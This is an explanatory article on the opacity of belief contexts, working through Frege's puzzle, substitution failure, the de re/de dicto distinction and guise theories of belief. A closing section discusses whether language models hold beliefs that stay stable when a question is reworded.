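# Opacity of belief contexts and whether attitudes must be the same under equivalent descriptions

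## What does it mean to say that belief contexts are opaque?

A belief report is a sentence that states what someone believes, such as "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly". Philosophers of language call the position after "believes that" an opaque context, which means that replacing an expression there with another for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Most positions in sentences are not opaque. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892, and in the 1950s the American philosopher W. V. Quine introduced much of the vocabulary now used to discuss it. The problem began as a puzzle about the meaning of sentences, but it also bears on what a belief is and on whether a person may reasonably believe something under one description while doubting it under another.

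### The substitution test

The standard example comes from the Superman stories, which philosophers treat as fact for the sake of the example. Lois Lane, a reporter, adores the flying hero Superman but takes little notice of her colleague Clark Kent. She does not know that they are the same man.

The problem with belief contexts involves an ordinary rule of logic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* states exactly. Under this rule, if an identity t₁ = t₂ and a sentence containing t₁ are both true, then replacing t₁ with t₂ in that sentence should also give a true sentence. For example, Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. Likewise, Superman is Clark Kent, and Superman is strong, so Clark Kent is strong, regardless of what Lois believes.

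The same test can be applied inside a belief report. Superman is Clark Kent, and Lois believes that Superman can fly. If the names can be swapped, it follows that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. Both premises are true, but the conclusion looks false, and Lois herself would deny it.

Lois's ignorance of the identity explains why she never draws the conclusion, but it does not fix the substitution rule, which has no premise about what she knows. The rule even implies that she does know the identity. She surely realizes that Superman is Superman, so by substitution she realizes that Superman is Clark Kent.

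Substitution also fails outside belief reports. "Istanbul" has eight letters and "Constantinople" does not, because the sentence is about the name, not the city. Quine modeled belief reports on quotation, and he called the position of the name "referentially opaque" because a name there does not seem to refer in the normal way. But in another of his examples, substitution fails even though the names do refer normally. The painter Giorgione was so called because of his size, and Giorgione was Barbarelli, yet Barbarelli was not so called because of his size. Both names refer to the painter, but the word "so" picks up whichever name precedes it. For this reason the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "opaque" as a loaded word and prefers "apparent substitution-failure". In its neutral sense, "opaque" means only that replacing a name can change the truth value, and leaves open why.

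### Extension, intension and hyperintension

If sameness of reference does not guarantee that replacing one term with another preserves the truth of a belief report, a stricter relation between the terms might. The usual test is to compare "believes that" with other words that attach to whole sentences.

The extension of an expression is what it picks out in the actual world. For a name this is its bearer, for a predicate the set of things it applies to, and for a sentence its truth value. The intension of an expression is what it picks out in each possible world, that is, in each way things could have been. Suppose someone's garage holds three cars, which are the only Bentley racing cars in existence. Then "car in the garage" and "Bentley racing car" have the same extension, but their intensions differ because the garage could have held a Bugatti.

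Whether a sentence formed with "not" is true depends only on the extension of the negated sentence, which is its truth value. "Rome is in Italy" and "snow is white" are both true, so their negations are both false, as is the negation of any other true sentence. With "necessarily", truth value is not enough. "Rome is in Italy" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true, but only the second is necessarily true. Replacing one sentence with another after "necessarily" preserves the truth value of the whole if the two are true in exactly the same possible worlds. For example, "necessarily, 2 + 2 = 4" remains true when "equilateral triangles are equiangular" replaces "2 + 2 = 4".

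"Believes that" does not seem to allow substitution even between necessarily equivalent sentences, meaning sentences true in the same possible worlds. A schoolgirl can believe that 75 × 12 = 900 and have doubts about Fermat's Last Theorem, although both are mathematical truths and so, on the usual view, true in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls an operator H hyperintensional if HA and HB can differ in truth value even though A and B are necessarily equivalent. The logician M. J. Cresswell introduced the word in 1975 for the narrower case in which substitution fails between logical equivalents, and later writers widened its meaning.

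Not everyone accepts the verdict on "believes". Some theories identify the content of a belief (what someone believes, as distinct from the sentence that expresses it) with a set of possible worlds. Defenders of these theories must explain away the schoolgirl example. They must also deal with logical omniscience, because their theories seem to imply that people believe every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they believe.

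Lois's case belongs here too. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a proper name picks out the same individual in every possible world in which it picks out anything. If so, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are true in exactly the same worlds. The two sentences then have the same intension as well as the same extension, yet Lois appears to believe only the first.

### Six ways to be equivalent

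Much of the disagreement about whether attitudes should stay the same when the description changes comes from the word "equivalent", which is used for relations that differ greatly in strength.

| Relation | Example | How one finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Same referent | "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" | By investigating the world |
| Necessarily equivalent | "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" | By mathematical proof |
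| Logically equivalent | "Mary is eating an ice cream" and "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John either is or is not eating chips" | By logic alone |
| Synonymous | "She is a lawyer" and "She is an attorney" | By knowing the words |
| Translations | "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" | By knowing both languages |
| Same words in a different format | One question with its answer options listed in reverse order | By looking |

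The rows overlap. Logically equivalent sentences, for which logic alone guarantees the same truth value, are always necessarily equivalent. But necessarily equivalent sentences need not be logically equivalent, since logic alone does not let us derive the sentence about triangles from the one about arithmetic. If Kripke is right about names, the Superman pair is also necessarily equivalent, though Lois might never discover this just by thinking. Some pairs are hard to classify. For example, "woodchuck" and "whistle-pig" name the same animal, but a competent speaker who uses both words may need a zoologist to tell her so.

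Exchanging dictionary synonyms inside a belief report may change its truth value, at least when one attitude is nested in another. The philosopher Benson Mates raised this difficulty in 1952. Perhaps nobody doubts that everyone believes that all lawyers are lawyers, but somebody may well doubt that everyone believes that all lawyers are attorneys. Translation causes less trouble in everyday reporting. A Czech speaker who has never heard of English can believe that Superman can fly, and an English speaker can report this correctly in words the Czech speaker would not understand.

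The requirement that attitudes stay the same when only the description changes is called invariance, and decision theorists also call it extensionality. There is no reason to expect the requirement to be equally reasonable for every case in the table. It is hard to blame Lois for violating it, since she could not discover the identity by reasoning from what she knows. Even a believer with unlimited memory, time and reasoning power could lack the evidence she lacks. But such a believer could work out every logical equivalence, so Lois's excuse does not apply to the sentences about Mary and John. Someone whose opinion flips when the answer options are listed in reverse order cannot justify the change by any difference in the options' content.

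### De re and de dicto

The inference about Lois can seem valid. She believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark, so she believes of Clark that he can fly, even though she wouldn't put it that way. Many philosophers think this reaction reflects a second reading of the report. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) makes the classic case for separating the two readings.

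Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and suspects him of being a spy. He also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph does not know that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy, then Ralph believes something he sincerely denies, since he readily says that Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy. We could instead say only that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is one. Both men are Ortcutt, so these reports are compatible only if the descriptions in them don't refer to him, and then neither report relates Ralph to anyone in particular. This gives up too much, because if no belief report can relate Ralph to Ortcutt, we lose the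 difference between believing that there are spies, as almost everybody does, and believing a particular person to be a spy.

Quine therefore distinguished two relations. One holds between a believer and a proposition, and is sensitive to how the proposition describes its object. The other holds between a believer, an attribute and an object. In this second sense, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, however a speaker picks Ortcutt out. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, because he believes this of the man at the beach. Quine denied that this makes Ralph's beliefs contradictory. They would be contradictory if Ralph believed that Ortcutt had the single attribute of both being and not being a spy, but Quine did not allow this to be inferred from the two separate beliefs.

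Philosophers now call a report *de re* ("about the thing") if it allows substitution and *de dicto* ("about what is said") if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* distinguishes this definition from two others. On the grammatical definition, a report is *de re* if the name stands outside the belief clause and only a pronoun remains inside, as in "Superman is such that Lois believes that he can fly". On the third, a report is *de re* if it ascribes a property directly to the object, as "Henry is tall" does to Henry and "'Henry' has five letters" does not. These definitions can classify the same report differently. For example, some theorists hold that "Sally believes that Bill is happy" allows substitution for "Bill" even though the name is inside the belief clause.

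On this account, "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is true when read de re and false when read de dicto. In a de re report, the speaker chooses how to identify the man, so Lois's objection is no evidence against it. A de dicto report has to identify him as Lois does, so her rejecting it is at least some reason to think it false.

### Reports, states and norms

A natural-sounding attitude report may not reveal what the person it describes has in mind. Suppose a commanding officer says that he wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first tomorrow, but has no idea who that is. The captain knows that it is Smith and tells him, "The CO wants you to go first." The report sounds natural, yet the officer has never had a thought about Smith in particular. Ernest Sosa, who published the example in 1970, took it to show that such de re reports can be true under undemanding conditions.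 Kripke compared cases of this kind to a mother in a toy shop telling her child that a stuffed animal is "a duck", which is natural to say but not strictly true. On either view, we can't infer the officer's state of mind from the captain's sentence alone. Openshaw, in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, raises a similar concern about the debate over whether thinking about a particular thing requires some acquaintance with it. He contends that the main argument against the requirement rests on poorly motivated claims about how people talk about attitudes.

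So Lois's case raises three questions. The first is whether the report "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is true. The second is whether she has two beliefs with different contents, or a single content that she accepts when she encounters it one way and rejects when she encounters it another. The third is whether she has violated a norm. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the example of a coherence norm that forbids believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", and whether she violates the coherence norm depends on whether the content of the second sentence is the negation of the content of the first.

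These questions are easy to confuse because the standard arguments move between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out one such argument in detail. The argument starts from a principle that Kripke named disquotation: someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. It adds the judgement that Lois is not irrational, and concludes that the two names are not interchangeable in reports about her. It therefore uses a claim about norms to support a claim about language. The argument may be sound, but a philosopher can also answer the questions separately and hold that the awkward report is true, that Lois has a belief she would never express with the name "Clark Kent", and that she is still blameless.

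All of this also applies to credences, which are degrees of belief measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two ways to elicit a person's credences. One is to offer her a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. If she takes the bet on P, she thinks P more likely. The other is to ask her for a number x, then pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if P turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Someone with credence 0.7 in P expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents from announcing 1, so she has reason to report her true credence. The Lockean thesis, which *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) invokes, says that a person believes whatever she gives a credence above some threshold. Lois would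 presumably pay a good deal for a bet that Superman will fly tomorrow and almost nothing for a bet that Clark Kent will, although the two bets pay out in exactly the same circumstances.

Whether attitudes must be the same under equivalent descriptions now matters in a dispute about whether language models have beliefs. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given a text called the prompt, and writes an answer by repeatedly adding a likely one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often get a question right and then fail on an equivalent rephrasing. Some researchers treat changing answers as a sign that there is no belief behind them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same neutral question three times, add two related questions if it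 is a yes-or-no question, and record "no belief" when the answers conflict. That verdict covers only the proposition being tested, and the test does not depend purely on rewording. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard instability under small changes of prompt as potentially the most serious threat to crediting models with beliefs and desires in general, though they sketch two replies. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, argue for the other side. They use a model's answers to some of 16 prompts about a case to infer one number between 0 and 1, which they read as its degree of belief. For the most capable models, that number predicts the answers to the remaining prompts well. They add that people contradict themselves in the same ways, so a test that took every such contradiction to rule out belief would also rule out many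 human beliefs.

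## Why does exchanging two names for one thing seem to change what a person believes?

In antiquity, people called a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is uninformative, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" states an astronomical discovery. This difference is puzzling if a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, because the two sentences then combine the same parts in the same way. Frege posed his puzzle in this form in 1892.

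A related problem concerns reports of what people know or believe. Hammurabi, the Babylonian king, presumably knew that Hesperus is Hesperus, but he seems not to have known that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Exchanging the names therefore seems to change whether the report is true, not only how much it tells us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two problems are the same if a difference in truth value between reports always reflects a difference in what the sentences inside them tell a person. Frege gave a single answer to both. But one can also hold that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative and that Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

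### The argument step by step

In practice, we infer from what Lois says that she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, even though this looks like a plain fact about her. We rely on the principle of disquotation, which lets us infer belief from assent. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) requires the assent to be sincere, which excludes lying, acting and irony, and given on reflection, which excludes slips of attention. He also sets aside sentences with words like "you", since someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that the reader is wonderful.

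With disquotation in place, the case against substitution runs as follows.

1. On reflection, Lois sincerely assents to "Superman is strong" and to "Clark Kent is not strong".
2. So, by disquotation, she believes that Superman is strong and she believes that Clark Kent is not strong.
3. Superman is Clark Kent.
4. Suppose that names for the same thing can replace each other in a belief report without changing its truth value.
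5. Then Lois also believes that Clark Kent is strong.
6. So she believes a content and its negation.
7. A rational person does not believe a content and its negation at the same time.
8. Lois is rational.

The last three lines cannot all be true. Most people would rather give up the assumption about names than call Lois irrational, because she cannot find her mistake by thinking harder.

A shorter version replaces the premise about rationality with converse disquotation, which lets us infer lack of belief from withheld assent. If Lois understands "Clark Kent is strong", has no reason to hide her opinion and still does not assent, then she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. But she believes that Superman is strong, so by substitution she does believe that Clark Kent is strong. The contradiction is now in what we say about Lois rather than among her beliefs.

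### What each theory gives up

| Position | Does Lois believe that Clark Kent is strong? | Rejected assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fregean | No | That the names refer to the man when they stand inside the report |
| Naive Russellian | Yes | That rational people never believe a content and its negation; converse disquotation |
| Contextualist | Usually not, but it depends on the context of the report | That the context stays the same when the name changes |
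| Believer in genuine opacity | No | Substitution itself |

Naive Russellians hold that a belief report concerns only objects and properties, not how the believer thinks of them. They are named after Bertrand Russell, who held that some thoughts contain the things they are about. On their view, Lois believes of one man both that he is strong and that he is not, but she is still rational because she holds the two beliefs in different ways. They also reject converse disquotation, which infers from Lois's refusal to assent that she does not believe the content. They think her refusal shows only that she does not accept the content when she thinks of it in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the inference to concluding that Sally did not walk to school because she did not walk there naked.

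Many of them add that "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" sounds false only because it is misleading, just as "John is sober today" is misleading when said of a man who never drinks. But listeners normally work out such suggestions from what a speaker literally says, and ordinary speakers probably don't realize, at any level, that they mean more by a belief report than they say.

Contextualists accept our ordinary judgments about these reports. On one version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the context of a report supplies a particular notion of the man, and the report is true only if Lois's belief involves that notion. Changing the name usually changes which notion the context supplies, so the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. Goodman and Lederman (2019) defend their own contextualist view as preferable to the Fregean and Russellian views.

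Kripke declined to blame substitution because a similar contradiction arises without it in another case. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears of a lovely city and assents to "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a grim part of London, picks up English from his neighbors without translating, and assents to "London is not pretty", not suspecting that the cities are the same. Disquotation in French and ordinary translation imply that he believes London is pretty, while disquotation in English implies that he believes it is not. Even if Pierre were a leading logician, he would have no way of noticing the conflict. Kripke compared the usual argument from Lois-type cases to refuting a hypothesis in topology using an inconsistent principle of set theory, where the absurd result does follow but does not show that the hypothesis is at fault.

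A Fregean can answer that translating "Londres" as "London" already exchanges one name for another. Kripke considered refusing the translation but thought this a desperate move, since "Londres" is the French name of the city. His comparison weakens the argument from Lois's case, though it doesn't show that substitution is valid.

### Frege's answer

Frege distinguished the reference of an expression from its sense, which is the way the expression presents what it refers to. "Hesperus" might present Venus as the bright body in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" as the bright body in the morning sky. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is then true because the names share a reference, and informative because their senses differ.

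Belief reports need a further step because Frege held that the reference of a complex expression depends only on the references of its parts, and that a sentence refers to its truth value. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" have the same truth value. If "believes" operated on truth values, a report that someone believes Superman is strong could not differ in truth value from a report that they believe Clark Kent is strong, and anyone who believed one truth would believe every truth.

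Frege proposed that verbs like "believes" shift the reference of the words that follow them. The name "Superman" refers to the man in "Superman is strong", but to its ordinary sense in "Lois believes that Superman is strong". The whole clause after "believes that" refers to the sense of the sentence, which Frege called a thought. On this view, belief is a relation to thoughts. Since "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses, swapping them makes the clause refer to a different thought, so Lois can believe that Superman is strong without believing that Clark Kent is.

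If names inside belief reports refer to their senses, the substitution rule still seems to hold. The rule lets us exchange expressions that have the same reference, and inside the reports "Superman" and "Clark Kent" do not. The premise "Superman is Clark Kent" is about the man. To exchange the names after "believes", we would need a premise that their senses are identical, which would be false. On this diagnosis, the bad inference is an equivocation, because the names refer to the man in the premise and to their senses in the reports. Similarly, "If Jane has tenure, then Jane has tenure" is a logical truth, and a speaker does not refute it by using "Jane" first for one woman and then for another.

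### Difficulties for the shift of reference

The American philosopher Donald Davidson objected in the late 1960s that it is "plainly incredible" that words change their meaning or reference when they follow "believes". He wanted to recover the view that they keep both, which philosophers call semantic innocence. Pronouns provide some evidence for this view. In "Galileo thought that the Earth moves, and he was right, because it does", the word "it" refers to a planet. The pronoun gets its reference from "the Earth", but on Frege's theory "the Earth" refers here to a sense rather than to the planet.

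Fregeans have two replies. They can keep senses but give up the claim that names shift their reference in belief clauses. Names would then refer normally everywhere, but the truth of a belief report would also depend on their senses, much as the truth of Quine's sentence about Giorgione depends on the name before "so-called". Or they can keep the shift and reinterpret the pronoun, as David Kaplan's work from the late 1960s suggests. "Jack believes that she went up first", said of Jill, would then mean "There is some way of thinking that picks out Jill, and Jack believes the thought that combines it with having gone up first". The objection therefore counts at most against the shift of reference, which the theory can do without. It is also doubtful that speakers can tell by intuition what a name refers to in a belief clause, since reference is a theoretical notion.

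Words like "I" raise a further problem for the simple Fregean theory. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." On this theory, "I" refers here to its ordinary sense, presumably the special way in which Smith thinks of himself. Alice does not think of Smith in that way. If she has a first-person way of thinking, it is a way of thinking of Alice, and a belief involving it would be that she herself will solve the problem.

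Names raise a similar difficulty, since their senses seem to vary between speakers. One person may think of Aristotle as the teacher of Alexander the Great, another as the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. It is therefore unclear what sense the name has in "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics", since those people probably think of Smith in many ways, and the speaker need not know any of them.

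Kripke noticed that this variation also undermines the argument for senses. Suppose Jones asserts, "Cicero was bald, but Tully was not," using two names for one Roman orator. Most people who know both names use them interchangeably. If Jones attaches different senses to them and we do not, we cannot report his belief in his own words, because they would mean something else when we used them. Disquotation, the inference from what a speaker says to what he believes, works across speakers only if they mean the same by their words. A Fregean can get around this, for example by introducing two new names with Jones's senses, but can no longer rely on disquotation alone.

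Fregeans usually reply to these cases by requiring similar senses instead of identical ones. Smith's report is true if Alice thinks of him in some way suitably related to the way he thinks of himself, and the report about many people is true if each of them thinks of Smith in a way suitably related to the speaker's. This reply needs an account of which ways of thinking are suitably related. If any two ways of thinking of the same person are, Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong after all, and if only identical ones are, the original problem returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this difficulty is probably not fatal, since the required relation could vary with the context of the report, but a Fregean who accepts this comes much closer to contextualism.

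Shared beliefs are a further test of the Fregean reply. Bill says "I am happy" and Lois believes him, so there seems to be something that Bill said and Lois believes. If their thoughts are only similar, there is no such thing. A Fregean could say that "the same thing" is loose talk here, as when we say that two people own the same car and mean the same model, though this takes the ordinary inference less literally than most people would.

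It is also unclear whether names have suitable senses at all. Many people can describe Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann only as leading physicists, yet they may still wonder whether the two names refer to one man or two. So different descriptions in the speaker's mind cannot always explain why exchanging names seems to change what a person believes. Some neo-Fregeans have replaced descriptions with mental files, so that the sense of a name is something like "the subject of this file". This gives the two names different senses, but it is open to a charge of circularity if Feynman is the subject of the file because the name on it refers to him.

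### Does Frege's distinction save the substitution rule?

In 1947 Rudolf Carnap, who rejected senses, wrote that the strongest argument for Frege's method was that it avoided a contradiction. Kaplan later thought a great merit of Frege's theory was that it required no special logic. In *Sense, reference and substitution*, Goodman and Lederman (2019) use three example sentences to argue that the theory lacks this merit.

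- A: If Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is Hesperus, and Hesperus is Phosphorus, then he knew that Hesperus is Phosphorus.
- B: If Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus is Phosphorus.
- C: If Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is Hesperus, and Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Sentence A is an instance of the substitution rule. Kaplan's Fregean calls it valid and says it seems false because the names equivocate, referring to Venus in the middle clause and to senses in the other two. Sentence B is an instance of the principle that whatever someone knows is true. C follows from A and B by elementary logic. If p stands for "Hesperus is Phosphorus", k for Kripke's knowing it, h for Hammurabi's trivial knowledge and q for Hammurabi's knowledge of the identity, then A is (h ∧ p) → q, B is k → p, and C is (h ∧ k) → q.

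But C is false, since Kripke knew the identity and Hammurabi did not. This time the Fregean cannot appeal to equivocation, because every planet name in C appears under exactly one "knows" or "knew", so each name refers to the same sense throughout. If a false sentence that does not equivocate cannot be valid, C is not valid. Logic preserves validity, so A or B must also be rejected. Goodman and Lederman keep B and reject A.

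One could object that "knows" is not a logical word, so B was never a logical truth. They answer that the argument works with any good status that B has and that a systematic theory of knowledge aims at. The status must belong to all valid sentences and to any logical consequence of sentences that have it, but not to any sentence that is false without equivocation. Another way out is to test a rule only on sentences in which each word always stands under the same number of attitude verbs. But the absurd rule "If someone knows that p, then not-p" also passes this test, because it has no instances of that kind.

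Pickel and Rabern (2020), in *Frege and saving substitution*, reply that Goodman and Lederman should have given up B. Fregeans who call A valid do so because A is true whenever we read each name the same way throughout. If the names refer to Venus everywhere, Hammurabi does not stand in the knowledge relation to a thought, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true. If they refer to senses everywhere, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" wrongly identifies two senses, and the conditional is again true. B fails this test because, when its words refer to their senses throughout, "Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true but the second half is not. They propose replacing B with "If Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, then it is true that Hesperus is Phosphorus", where both clauses refer to a thought.

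The dispute is therefore about whether B is valid as it stands. Pickel and Rabern's position is consistent, but the rule they preserve is of little use for belief reports. They accept that A is valid although people who utter it normally say something false, and that B is invalid although people who utter it normally say something true. Nobody could use such a rule to get from "Lois believes that Superman is strong", in its ordinary sense, to the same report about Clark Kent. Fregeans on both sides of the dispute therefore reach the same conclusion about what Lois believes.

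### If substitution really fails

Goodman and Lederman mean their conclusion to encourage work on what logic looks like without the substitution rule, not to be an objection to senses. Caie, Goodman and Lederman (2019) take up that project in *Classical Opacity* and find that the failure extends to properties. If substitution has false instances and the usual logic of "all" and "some" holds, then x and y can be the same thing without having all the same properties. For example, Hesperus has the property of being known by the ancients to be visible at night, and Phosphorus lacks it, though Hesperus is Phosphorus.

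Many philosophers think it absurd that Superman could have a property Clark Kent lacks, since they are the same man. On this view, if Superman is, in the de re sense, someone Lois believes can fly, then so is Clark Kent. Caie and colleagues show what denying this involves by deriving substitution from a series of harmless-looking steps. Hesperus is Phosphorus. So for a property to belong to Hesperus just is for it to belong to Phosphorus. In particular, for Hesperus to be known by the ancients to be visible at night just is for Phosphorus to be so known. Then knowing that Hesperus is visible at night was, for the ancients, the same thing as knowing that Phosphorus is, and they knew both or neither. Anyone who believes in genuine opacity must reject one of these steps, and Caie and colleagues develop consistent theories that reject one or other of the first two inferences.

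Bacon and Russell (2017), in *The Logic of Opacity*, combine failures of substitution with the view that a name's meaning is just its bearer. Their logic does not require Fregean senses. So even if exchanging two names changes the truth of a report, it does not follow that the names differ in meaning.

### The puzzle without reports

So far the evidence has mostly been intuitions about which belief reports are true. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, thinks these intuitions are a poor guide to belief itself and starts instead from how beliefs explain behavior and feeling. Fred reads in the morning paper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books but is not personally affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, an eccentric neighbor he is very fond of, has died, and Fred is distraught. Twain and Clemens were the same man. If a belief is only a relation to a content,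 and this content differs from one about somebody else only in which man it is about, then Fred already believed that Clemens had died before he met the grocer, and he gained no new belief that could explain his grief.

If Fred had skipped the newspaper that morning, everyone would accept the obvious explanation, and it is hard to see why reading about Twain should rule it out. The philosopher Jerry Fodor once proposed treating such cases as exceptions to the laws of psychology, but they are too common for that. Heck describes seeing a cat outside the study window and realizing after a minute or two that it was Joe, an indoor cat who had got out. Recognizing something often means discovering an identity in this way, and a psychology that could not explain it would leave out a large part of human thought.

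Heck concludes that Fred does acquire a new belief from the grocer. This conclusion is stronger than intuitions about belief reports can support, because it does not depend on how anyone uses the word "believes". But it does not establish Frege's theory, which needs a further argument to show that the new belief has a new content. Fred could have two beliefs with the same content, only one of which is connected with his affection for his neighbor.

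## Can a rational person accept and reject the same content under different guises?

If Fred's belief that Sam Clemens has died has the same content as his earlier belief that Mark Twain has died, something else must distinguish the two beliefs. Many philosophers call it a guise, a way of thinking of an object or content. A person can think of one content under several guises without realizing that it is the same content. On this view, "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" have the same content, consisting of a certain man and the property of being strong. Lois accepts that content under one guise and rejects it under another.

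### What Lois believes and how she believes it

In the late 1970s, the American philosopher John Perry drew the distinction behind this view, between what someone believes and how she believes it. He argued that each can vary without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob both think "I am hungry". They believe in the same way, but Ann's belief is about Ann and Bob's is about Bob. If Bob points at Ann and thinks "She is hungry", he believes the same thing as Ann, but in a different way. Frege held that the way a person thinks of something is part of what she thinks, so on his view the two can't vary independently.

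Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, builds an analysis of belief on a similar distinction. He takes belief to involve a believer, a content and a guise, and writes BEL for the relation between them. BEL(A, p, g) means that person A accepts content p when taking it under guise g. This gives three attitudes that are easy to run together:

- A believes p if and only if BEL(A, p, g) holds for at least one guise g under which A grasps p.
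- A withholds belief from p if and only if BEL(A, p, g) fails for at least one guise g under which A grasps p.
- A fails to believe p if and only if BEL(A, p, g) holds for no guise g under which A grasps p.

Lois grasps contents about Superman under at least two guises, one she connects with the name "Superman" and one she connects with "Clark Kent".

| Guise | Content: he is strong | Content: he is not strong |
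|---|---|---|
| The one Lois connects with "Superman" | Accepts | Rejects |
| The one Lois connects with "Clark Kent" | Rejects | Accepts |

Accepting a content under one guise is enough for believing it, so Lois believes that the man is strong and also believes that he is not. Not accepting a content under one guise is enough for withholding belief from it, so she also withholds belief from both contents. This description of her is consistent, because a person can withhold belief from a content she believes. She does not fail to believe either content, which would be incompatible with believing it. When she shakes her head at "Clark Kent is strong", we can infer only that she withholds belief.

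Some of the consequences are startling. "Clark Kent is Superman" has the same content as "Superman is Superman", which Lois accepts, so she believes that Clark Kent is Superman. Since she also accepts "Clark Kent is not Superman", she believes that Superman is not Superman. And if she thinks that Superman is stronger than Clark Kent, she believes that Superman is stronger than Superman. Salmon and Thomas McKay have argued that she still need not believe that Superman is stronger than himself. They point out that being stronger than oneself is a single property, which differs from the relation of being stronger than, even when that relation is applied to the same man twice. Lois has never thought that anybody has that property.

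### Two consistency norms

A guise theorist who says that Lois believes a content and its negation must explain why she is not irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two norms:

- It is irrational to believe a content and its negation at the same time.
- It is irrational to believe a content and its negation in the same way at the same time.

If "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" have the same content, Lois breaks the norm against accepting a content and its negation. She does not break the norm against accepting both in the same way, because she accepts the content when she thinks of the man as Superman and its negation when she thinks of him as Clark Kent. Someone who accepted both "Superman is strong" and "Superman is not strong" while thinking of him in the same way would break both norms.

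Guise theorists have a reason for adding the words about guises besides getting the right answer. Kripke notes that we censure people who contradict themselves more than people who are merely mistaken, because anyone with contradictory beliefs is supposed to be in a position to notice and correct them. Lois is not in that position, since she can't tell from her beliefs alone that they concern the same man. So even if her beliefs are contradictory, the usual reason for condemning contradictions doesn't apply to her.

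Rules about inference need a similar revision. Salmon discusses the principle that if a rational person believes p and knows that q trivially follows from p, she would be justified in coming to believe q on that basis, unless she has reason to give up p instead. He holds that the principle fails in cases like Lois's. Every content trivially follows from itself, and Lois believes that Superman is strong. But if someone asks her whether Clark Kent is strong, she would not be justified in answering yes because of that belief, since what she may reasonably infer depends on the guises as well as the contents.

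Heck asks why guises should not count as part of a belief's content, given how much they are used to explain. Nobody thinks that the content of a belief is just its truth value, since everybody would then believe everything. But someone could defend that theory in the same way that guise theorists defend theirs, by saying that people believe the truth value "true" in many different ways. Guise theorists have to explain why this defence is better in their own case.

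Those who take contents to be made up of objects and properties can appeal to agreement. Ann and Bob seem to believe the same thing when he thinks "She is hungry", which would be hard to explain if the way each of them thinks of her were part of the content. If contents were truth values, agreement would be much too easy, since two people would agree whenever each believed some truth, whatever it was about. A content made up of objects and properties lies between these extremes. Heck does not think the comparison with truth values refutes the view, and defends the possibility that Fred's two beliefs share a content. But the comparison does show that the availability of a third item isn't enough to settle what belongs to the content.

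### Do belief reports mention guises?

Guise theorists can agree about Lois's state of mind and still disagree about the sentence "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong". Salmon and Scott Soames are naive Russellians, so they hold that it mentions only the content and is true. They must then explain why almost everyone thinks it false. Salmon offers three explanations, using Lois's failure to realize that Clark Kent is Superman:

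- We may confuse that alleged failure with her failure to realize that the sentence "Clark Kent is Superman" is true, which is a fact about words.
- We see that Lois does not accept the content when someone puts it to her in those words, and wrongly conclude that she doesn't believe it at all.
- We commonly use a report to convey how the person takes the content as well as which content it is, and so treat a misleading report as a false one.

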